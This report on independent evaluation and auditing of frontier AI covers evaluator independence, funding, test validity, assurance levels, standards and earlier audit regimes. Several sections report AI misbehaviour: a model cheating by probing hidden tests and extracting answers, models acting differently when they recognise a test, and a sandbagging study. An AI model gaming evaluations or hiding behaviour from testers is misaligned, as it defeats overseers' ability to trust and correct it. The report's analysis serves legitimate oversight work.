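### The AI Office's scoring system

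Officials also need a way to decide which evaluators are qualified and independent enough for the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Office presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026, attended by experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says the aim is to score evaluators on their qualifications and their independence. To be independent, an evaluator should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

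Participants were mostly positive but had questions and concerns, including about how to score financial and management independence. The European Commission says its views may change as the field develops. A score is more informative than a pass because evaluators differ in how much they depend on developers, but adding the parts into a total could be misleading. An evaluator with superb expertise might get a respectable total even if its fee depends on the result. Requiring a minimum score for each part would prevent this.

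### What honesty costs an auditor

The financial incentive can be written as a simple inequality. (This is an illustration, not an established law of how auditors behave.) An auditor that cares only about money will report honestly when

*p* × *F* > *L*

Here *p* is the chance that somebody detects a false report, *F* is the penalty, and *L* is the future income the auditor would lose by giving an unfavourable report.

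Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years, unless it reports something unwelcome. Then *L* is $2.5 million. A regulator has a second team repeat 10% of audits, and the team would notice half of the false reports, so *p* is 5%. If the penalty is $10 million, the expected cost of lying is

0.05 × $10 million = $500,000

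This is far less than $2.5 million, so lying pays.

The regulator could have the second team repeat more than half of all audits, which would be expensive. It could instead raise the penalty above $50 million, but a small auditor couldn't pay that. An auditor with $3 million in assets can't lose more than that, so *p* would have to exceed 83%, and repeating every audit would raise *p* only to 50%.

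Reducing *L* is much easier. If a fund assigns auditors at random and pays them the same whatever they find, an unfavourable report costs the auditor nothing, and the original 5% chance of a $10 million penalty is more than enough.

Real evaluators also care about their reputations and about telling the truth, and most would not lie for $2 million. But they can be lenient without lying. A second team could not easily prove that an evaluator stopped testing a day early or described an alarming result in mild language. For such behaviour *p* is close to zero, so penalties do little and the size of *L* matters more. *L* can also include losses other than fees. An unpaid nonprofit that loses access to a developer's models may lose its best research and the donations that research attracts.

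### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on evaluator independence comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to submit an audit every year and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

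The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for the new arrangement, while the others continued to hire auditors as before. The new arrangement had four elements:

1. Plants could no longer choose. Each received a randomly assigned auditor.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool and was fixed in advance.
3. Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and took the same readings again. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
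4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also arranged independent readings at plants under the old system to check whether the ordinary audits were truthful. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but the independent readings showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

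Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The improvement also appeared among auditors who worked under both systems at the same time. These auditors were more honest at the plants where they had less to lose by being honest, so the old system's problem wasn't just that it had attracted dishonest people.

The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to those of the other plants. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from a regulator that knew their true emissions. The average effect is fairly modest, but most studies of auditing can't show even that much, because they measure only the quality of the reports.

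In the inequality, random assignment and central payment reduced *L*, the backchecks raised *p*, and the accuracy payments gave auditors more to lose. Since the researchers introduced most of these changes together, we can't tell from the experiment how well any one of them would work alone. For example, if a government adopted central payment without the backchecks, auditors might have no reason to lie but also little reason to visit the plant.

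### Studies that companies commission or sponsor

Education research offers a comparison closer to an AI developer hiring an outside tester. *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (Betsy Wolf and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations that a programme's developer had carried out or commissioned with evaluations by independent parties. The studies came from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database of education research reviews. Average effects were substantially larger in the developers' group.

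Wolf and colleagues found evidence that this is not just because developers with good programmes are more willing to pay for a study. The developers' group includes work by outside researchers, so hiring an outsider, as many evaluation conditions require, may leave much of the problem that arises when developers run their own studies. Unpublished studies may be part of the reason.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined the results of papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked, so if 50 of 100 studies without industry money reported this, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would be expected to. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

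These comparisons are observational, and manufacturers may sponsor trials of products they have good reason to think will work. The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, such as how they assigned patients to treatments, and did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who got which treatment). A sponsor can get a favourable result from a well-run study by choosing a convenient question, such as whether its drug works better than a weak alternative. Likewise, a careful reader of an AI evaluation could find no error in the tests and still miss that the developer had chosen an easy claim to test.

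### Who should pay

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that how to fund evaluators was still an open question. There are four main options.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main risk to independence |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluated company | It can pay quickly, and those who create the risk bear the cost | The evaluator wants the next contract |
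| A pooled levy on developers | No single company controls the fee | Developers may influence the fund together |
| Government | It can combine payment with legal powers | Political pressure, and budgets that politicians can cut |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator doesn't need the developer's money | Donors' interests, and grants that may end |

Companies normally pay their own financial auditors, and this can work tolerably well when auditors have many clients and face real penalties. Arthur Andersen's work for Enron is the famous exception. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. A rule against other business with the developer, like the one in the Forum's letter, would have removed the consulting fees but not the audit fee.

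Koivula and Tlaie propose a levy. Leading AI companies would each pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They calculate that at 2025 levels of spending, this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large US companies pay for their financial audits. Evaluators working with a single company would have to rotate after a set period.

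This is the closest of the four to the Gujarat design, because the evaluated party neither chooses the evaluator nor pays it directly. Its weak point is the fund's management. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, but they also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, should provide the initial money. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes the fund's choices can threaten to stop contributing. A compulsory levy would remove that threat but would require legislation.

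A government can also pay evaluators directly, as IARPA did in TrojAI, but ministers may not want bad news about an industry they are promoting. According to CNBC, President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and a testing agency under a president with that view might struggle to get a larger budget. Multi-year funding and a duty to publish would partly protect such an agency.

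Philanthropy now pays for much of the work. METR is funded by donations and takes no fee for its evaluations, but NDTV reports that AI companies give it access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models). Adan and colleagues rightly treat these two kinds of support differently. A charity can't normally take back a grant mid-project, whereas a company may be able to withdraw free use of its models at any time. An evaluator that replaces fees with donations therefore still depends on companies for access.

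An evaluator's independence probably depends more on whether the developer selects it than on whether the developer pays it. If a regulator picks the evaluator and sets the fee, the developer can pay without gaining much influence. But if a charity pays and the developer picks the evaluator, the evaluator still needs to please the developer to be chosen again.

### When few evaluators are qualified

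Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, and measuring dust from a chimney is a standard job. Frontier AI has fewer qualified evaluators, and its tests are less standardised. Suppose only three organisations can properly test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. One has just hired two people from the developer, and another does paid work for a rival. Strict rules on personal ties would leave a single candidate, so random assignment would be impossible and there would be no second team to do backchecks.

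A funder or regulator in this position could still use parts of the Gujarat design. Central payment works even with only one evaluator. Instead of choosing the evaluator at random, the regulator could randomly choose which training runs or test transcripts the evaluator examines, so that the developer couldn't offer only the best ones. People without the rarest expertise could recheck the simpler parts of the work, such as whether the evaluator scored its transcripts correctly. Staff with recent ties to the developer could help with the testing but have no say over the conclusion, as on the heart specialists' panels.

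A shortage of evaluators may help those that exist, because a developer that can't replace an evaluator has less power to impose bad terms on it. This holds only if the developer must have an evaluation. If the law doesn't require one, the developer may deny access to an evaluator that insists on publishing everything.

A backcheck is also harder to interpret in AI. Two competent technicians measuring the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests that one was careless or dishonest. AI evaluators may disagree even when both are competent, because one found a better way to draw out the model's abilities. A regulator that fined evaluators for every disagreement would encourage them all to run the same tests. It could more fairly penalise them for clear-cut breaches, such as leaving out a failed run or claiming to have read records they never opened.

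The size of the effects in Gujarat, American schools or drug trials is therefore a poor guide to AI. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over, because the motives are similar and the evidence comes from three quite different fields. Frontier developers also have much more money at stake than a dye factory in Gujarat, and their evaluators' work is harder to check.

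## Quality standards for evaluations and audits

An independent evaluator can still run a bad test, or draw too confident a conclusion from a good one. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 multiple-choice questions about hacking, the model gets 40 right, and the evaluator reports that the developer has the risk of cyberattacks under control. The test is poor because a model that answers badly might still break into a network if it had tools and time. Even a perfect test of hacking ability wouldn't support the conclusion, because the evaluator tested one model but made a claim about the whole company.

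### Construct validity

Evaluators cannot observe a model's honesty or reasoning ability directly, so they give it tasks and treat the score as evidence. The score has high construct validity if it is good evidence of the property it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a maths benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A model that had memorised the problems would score well without reasoning.

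The team building the deception detector could easily make a similar mistake. It wants to catch answers that mislead the user, but the easiest examples to collect are false statements. A model can say something false by accident, and it can mislead people with carefully chosen truths, so a detector that scored 95% on false statements might only detect whether a statement is false, not whether it is deceptive.

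Bean and 28 other reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Of the articles, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

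Test items can be unrepresentative even when each one is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model that does well on it may still struggle with larger numbers.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only known risks, typically with fixed prompts. About 79% reduced safety to a pass rate, which treats a rude reply and a working weapon design as equal failures. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity.

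A pass rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common those requests are in real use. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an old model that refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content:

- self-harm: 0.022 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00001
- sexual content: 0.152 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.009

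The table gives 0.0012 for the second product, which doesn't match the inputs it lists. The model would answer roughly 800 times as many requests of the second kind, even though the two refusal rates look fairly similar. This ratio measures frequency, not harm, and a single answer about self-harm could do more damage than all the others.

Benchmarks for AI agents are newer and, if anything, less well tested. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 of them and finds that nobody had validated the results against data on real incidents. A developer therefore can't say whether agents that score 98% on one of these benchmarks cause fewer accidents than agents that score 80%.

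### Elicitation

A model may be able to do something that it doesn't do when first asked. Elicitation is the effort to draw out its full ability or worst behaviour during a test. It includes rewording instructions, giving the model more time and improving the "harness", the software that supplies its tools, tracks its work and lets it retry.

The amount of effort put into an evaluation can change its result considerably. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still increasing at the highest budget. In such cases, evaluators should report the result as a lower bound on the model's ability.

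A low success rate can also be more worrying than it looks. If a model succeeds in 2% of break-in attempts and each attempt costs $50 (invented figures), a successful break-in costs $2,500 on average. Many criminals could afford that. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider reporting this expected cost when they can measure success over repeated attempts.

Evaluators can also go wrong in the other direction by adjusting their prompts until the model does well on the particular questions in the test. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide that government AI institutes completed in July 2026, suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets:

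1. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, to see how the model behaves.
2. A tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the questions, for improving prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set, typically 20 to 30%, which the evaluator uses only for the final result.

This prevents evaluators from tuning on the questions they report, but it leaves few questions for the final result when the benchmark is small. With 100 questions, only about 25 would be left. If the model got half of them right, the 95% margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. However, the guide calls the split a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of each set is usually what matters.

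### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that a model has an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR had the model's outputs on a standard set of tasks but could not settle on a number because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness.

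METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
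|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

The right scoring rule depends on the claim. A company deciding whether to give the model a week's programming work should count cheating as failure, because it wants working software. But this rule may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. An official worried about AI agents that get around security controls has reason to look at the cheating itself, which shows skill at finding weaknesses, though counting it as success in a programming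 test would be a strange way to measure that skill.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but had to base this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The external evaluation therefore relied partly on the developer's own tests. METR disclosed this, and also that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

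The same problem had arisen in milder form with GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. METR first estimated its time horizon at about 13 hours, then reduced the estimate to about six after reviewing the model's successes for cheating. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model above ten hours, its application to GPT-5.4 would have depended on how cheating was scored.

### A hundred runs without a failure

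Developers and evaluators often want to show that something almost never happens. Suppose an evaluator gives an AI agent 100 tasks and checks whether it deletes files that it should leave alone. It never does. If *p* is the true rate of deletion, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

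The true rate may well be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate just under 3%, which could mean nearly 30,000 unwanted deletions over a million tasks. For larger tests with no failures, the highest rate that can't be ruled out is about 3 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs.

This calculation requires the runs to be independent. If the evaluator had used ten tasks and repeated each ten times, and the agent always behaved the same way on a given task, there would be only ten independent results. The upper bound would be about 26%.

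The runs must also resemble real use. An agent that is careful with tidy test folders might be less careful with a real company's disorganised files. More runs in the tidy folders would make the bound smaller but no more relevant to real use.

### Evaluation awareness

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It breaks the assumption that tests resemble real use, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test.

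An invented example shows how badly this can distort the bound. An agent deletes files in 20% of tasks when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. It recognises 95% of tests. The evaluator would therefore see deletions in only 1% of runs on average, and the chance of seeing none in 100 runs is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

More than a third of the time, the evaluator would report that the agent's rate was probably below 3% when its rate in real use was close to 20%.

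Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for a related behaviour, deliberate underperformance. According to OpenAI, Apollo gave the model reason to think that high scores might stop its release or lead the company to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring, but in 52% of these samples its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% in the comparison samples. The result doesn't show whether the model answered honestly because it wasn't inclined to deceive or because it had noticed the test. Readers given only the score wouldn't have known about this uncertainty.

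Researchers can't rely on models' written reasoning to reveal who the models think they are talking to. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought they were talking to employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models.

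In METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's cheating and other misbehaviour were fairly obvious, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since it could have learned to avoid detection. METR says a normal test before release can't settle whether a model has done so, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Clean results therefore become harder to interpret as models improve, although finding misbehaviour is strong evidence.

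The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who told Krywko that he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants evaluators to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Records of real use would help. Steinhardt objects that randomly sampling such records doesn't let evaluators anticipate new problems. Both points are right, so an evaluator would ideally use deliberately difficult tests to look for new failures and samples of real use to estimate how common the known ones are.

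### How much confidence an audit deserves

An accountant giving limited assurance reports that nothing alarming came to light. Reasonable assurance requires more checking and allows the accountant to conclude that the claim is correct, though not guarantee it.

Suppose a developer promised to run a hacking test on each of 200 model versions but skipped it for ten of them. An auditor who checks ten records at random has a 59% chance of missing every omission, while one who checks 60 has less than a 3% chance. The first auditor could truthfully report finding no problems, and a reader who didn't know how many records were checked couldn't distinguish that report from one that found no problems in 60 records.

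Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea to frontier developers with four **AI Assurance Levels** (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor accepts more of the company's claims without verifying them.

| Level | Typical duration | Access | What the auditor assumes | What can go undetected | When feasible (estimate from January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, its chain of thought, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says is true | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and gaps between documents and practice | Already |
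| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, incident records and staff from several departments | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples, and long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant staff and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
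| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit could find that a model writes working code for cyberattacks, but it probably wouldn't discover a secret model. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's own tests to check that the company ran them as described, which could reveal that it reported only its best results. AAL-4 is meant to convince even a rival government, for example if the United States and China wanted to verify an agreement on AI safety.

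Audits at the lower levels can also miss problems when nobody is hiding anything. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the best-known model and overlook a riskier one elsewhere in the company. They also describe "configuration drift". For example, an auditor might correctly find that an agent is safe without internet access, and the company might switch that access on a week later.

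In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits AAL-1 fairly well. METR had API access to the final model and a less restricted version, could read the model's reasoning, and received written answers to questions about the company. METR's later work at Anthropic and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI are closer to AAL-2, because they involve months of work and access to internal records and staff. But Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods, so its conclusions can't extend to the whole company.

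Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier AI to reach at least AAL-1, and think the leading companies should soon move to AAL-2. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Several people who worked on the proposal belong to organisations that evaluate AI models and would probably get more work if companies adopted it. Their list of what each level misses is still useful to buyers because it gives them reasons not to rely too much on a cheap audit.

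The word "assurance" also has a competing meaning. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a constructive process that continues throughout a system's development and examines how people built the system as well as how it performs. The paper reserves "audit" for a check of the results, usually after release. The researchers tried their method on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing assistance, neither of which was a frontier model, then interviewed six experts. They regard this as early evidence that the method works. A contract that promises "AI assurance" should therefore specify which kind of assurance and at what level.

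### What the main standards require

Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer must include. Several standards and guides cover parts of such an audit.

AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union produced the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the guide supports outside evaluators and builds on NIST's AI 800-2, which partly explains why the two documents agree. NIST published AI 800-2 as a draft, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026.

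NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a broader standard, which NIST would pass as a draft to a US industry committee. The committee could then propose it to ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. The outline usefully distinguishes *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether it suits its intended use. The hiring software in the earlier example could have passed verification with its 3.7% error rate and failed validation at the hospital.

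OpenAI wrote its guidance as a company whose models outsiders evaluate. It asks evaluators to test those models with at least Codex, its own coding agent. This could make its products look better, but it also makes dangerous abilities easier to find. A developer that wanted to hide those abilities would prefer a stripped-down harness.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. ISO and IEC's AI standards committee produced both. An accredited certificate shows that a competent body found the company's management procedures satisfactory, but not that a particular model is safe.

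STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published it as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) after consulting governments, AI companies, academics and outside evaluators. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government institute, that publicly vouches for them.

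| Document | Applies to | Main requirements or advice | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network's guide | Outside evaluators running automated tests | Define the construct, separate tuning from final questions, keep full logs, report uncertainty, look for cheating and evaluation awareness | Excludes agents, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmark tests of language models | Practices for valid, transparent and reproducible tests | Voluntary |
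| NIST outline for an international standard | AI systems of all kinds | Shared definitions, and a process for choosing methods that suit the objective | Little technical detail |
| OpenAI's guidance | Outside tests of abilities and safeguards | State the claim, harness, budget and elicitation method, and check for effects that could distort the score | Does not settle how to test for misalignment |
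| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Competence and proper procedures in certification audits | Does not test models |
| STREAM | Developers' reports on chemical and biological tests | Describe the threat, questions, scoring, elicitation, results, comparison with humans, and interpretation | Covers reporting, and only benchmarks |

None of these replaces AEF-1, which covers the conditions an evaluator works under. The only rule with some legal force is in the EU's Code of Practice. According to the international network, an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is right for the test itself) and external validity (it holds outside the test), and to be reproducible. A developer that signs the Code could use the other documents to show that it meets these requirements, but no single document would cover all of them.

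### Scoring the developers' reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to score three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, and all three authors then discussed any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

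Together, the reports fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single report came close to that number. OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its best-described test and eight of 22 for another. Anthropic's best score was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was five of 19. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a specific result that would have proved its conclusion wrong.

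Some omissions changed what readers could learn. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology skills test, which suggested no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the new model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others, though on one test the experts had taken a harder version.

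The sample is small and includes only companies that already published a lot. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the scores show what developers chose to report without a standard. McCaslin led the work on the standard and helped with the scoring, but the rationale for each judgement is published, so others can check it.

Full marks for reporting would not prove that the tests were good, because a developer could fully describe a badly chosen benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting results, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present complete documentation as evidence of a rigorous evaluation. Good reporting helps mainly by letting others find flaws in the tests, as SecureBio did for o3 with a harder test.

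### Standards that go out of date

Many people in the field worry that a fixed standard will be obsolete by the time it is agreed. NIST partly accepts this, since its outline avoids specific technical requirements on the grounds that the field is changing too fast. The international network's guide illustrates the problem. It mainly covers automated tests of single models and leaves agents to other documents, although many of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved agents. UK AISI says the network's next round of work will give particular attention to agents.

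An outdated standard can be worse than none if it requires companies to keep running a test that every model now passes. Developers would get a certificate for passing it, and evaluators would have less time for more useful work.

The usual approach is to standardise the process and let evaluators choose the tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft from August that does this. Organisations would build their own assessments in four stages, choosing tests and tools according to what they want to know. Such a framework will probably stay useful longer than a list of benchmarks, but it also gives evaluators more freedom to choose poor tests, and two assessments that follow it could be impossible to compare.

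A stricter compromise is to make the reporting rules permanent and let everything else expire. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should state the assumptions behind a conclusion, and that the conclusion should lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds, for instance when the developer gives an agent a new tool. Regulators could likewise retire benchmarks once most new models pass them. But they could keep a rule requiring evaluators to report how many times a model cheated and how the result changes if cheating counts as success. That rule would be just as useful for the tasks that replace METR's, which may soon be too easy to measure new models.

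## What earlier evaluation requirements produced

The audit laws and standards for frontier AI are too new for anyone to know what they will produce, but some older evaluation requirements have a record. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, and the EU requires audits of large online platforms. The US government makes states evaluate experiments with their health insurance programmes, and one of its education funds made every grantee pay for an independent evaluation.

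### Bias audits in New York City

The New York City Council passed *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* in November 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. It applies to software that scores or selects candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results and notified candidates. The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the outcome.

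The audit mostly consists of calculating an **impact ratio** for each racial group and sex, which is the share of that group the tool selects divided by the share for the most selected group. If a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. Under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.3 can comply by publishing the figure, though other discrimination laws still apply.

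Five months after the law took effect, *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reported that 155 students had checked 391 employers. Of those employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to candidates.

The students couldn't tell whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could therefore use identical software, and only the one that gave the score the most weight would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered.

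An employer with no audit on its website may therefore have no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have disliked an audit's result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues list seven explanations of this kind and call the situation "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which of these employers are breaking the law. The compliance rate also depends on how many of the 391 employers the law covers. To take two hypothetical figures, 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covered 20 employers, but 6% if it covered 300.

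Employers also have a reason not to publish bad ratios. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 over a year, but publishing a bad ratio could expose them to a discrimination case that costs much more. Nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8, which may be because the tools were mostly fair or because employers with worse results didn't publish them.

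In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no public collection and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. In this larger sample, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because reports in the first sample averaged about 30 ratios each, and one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%.

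The audits' most common weakness was missing data. In 83% of them, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left those people out of the calculation. Suppose that the 45% in the example above represents 45 of 100 Black applicants, and that another 60 applicants didn't state their race. If all 60 were Black and the tool rejected every one of them, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be

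45 ÷ (100 + 60) ≈ 28%

and the impact ratio would be 0.56 instead of 0.9. If the tool selected all 60, the ratio would be 1.31. Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits like these for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to one group. When they assumed the same mix as among the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

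Some audits used no data from real applicants. About 16% of the reports relied on "test data", and in one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which can't show how a tool treats people. The law also lets employers rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, even if they contributed little or none of it. An auditor could follow the city's rules and still produce a poor audit because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the rules largely let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

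New York City's consumer protection department, which enforces the city's AI hiring law, rarely noticed problems. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its work in December 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached it. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and having the tools demonstrated where appropriate.

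### Audits of large platforms in the EU

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor to assess their compliance with the Act at least once a year. The Commission names the companies that count as very large, so a missing report is easy to notice. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) records that 19 providers published their first reports at the end of 2024.

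An auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it isn't positive, the auditor must recommend changes. KPMG (2026), an accounting firm that sells audits, compared the first two rounds:

| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

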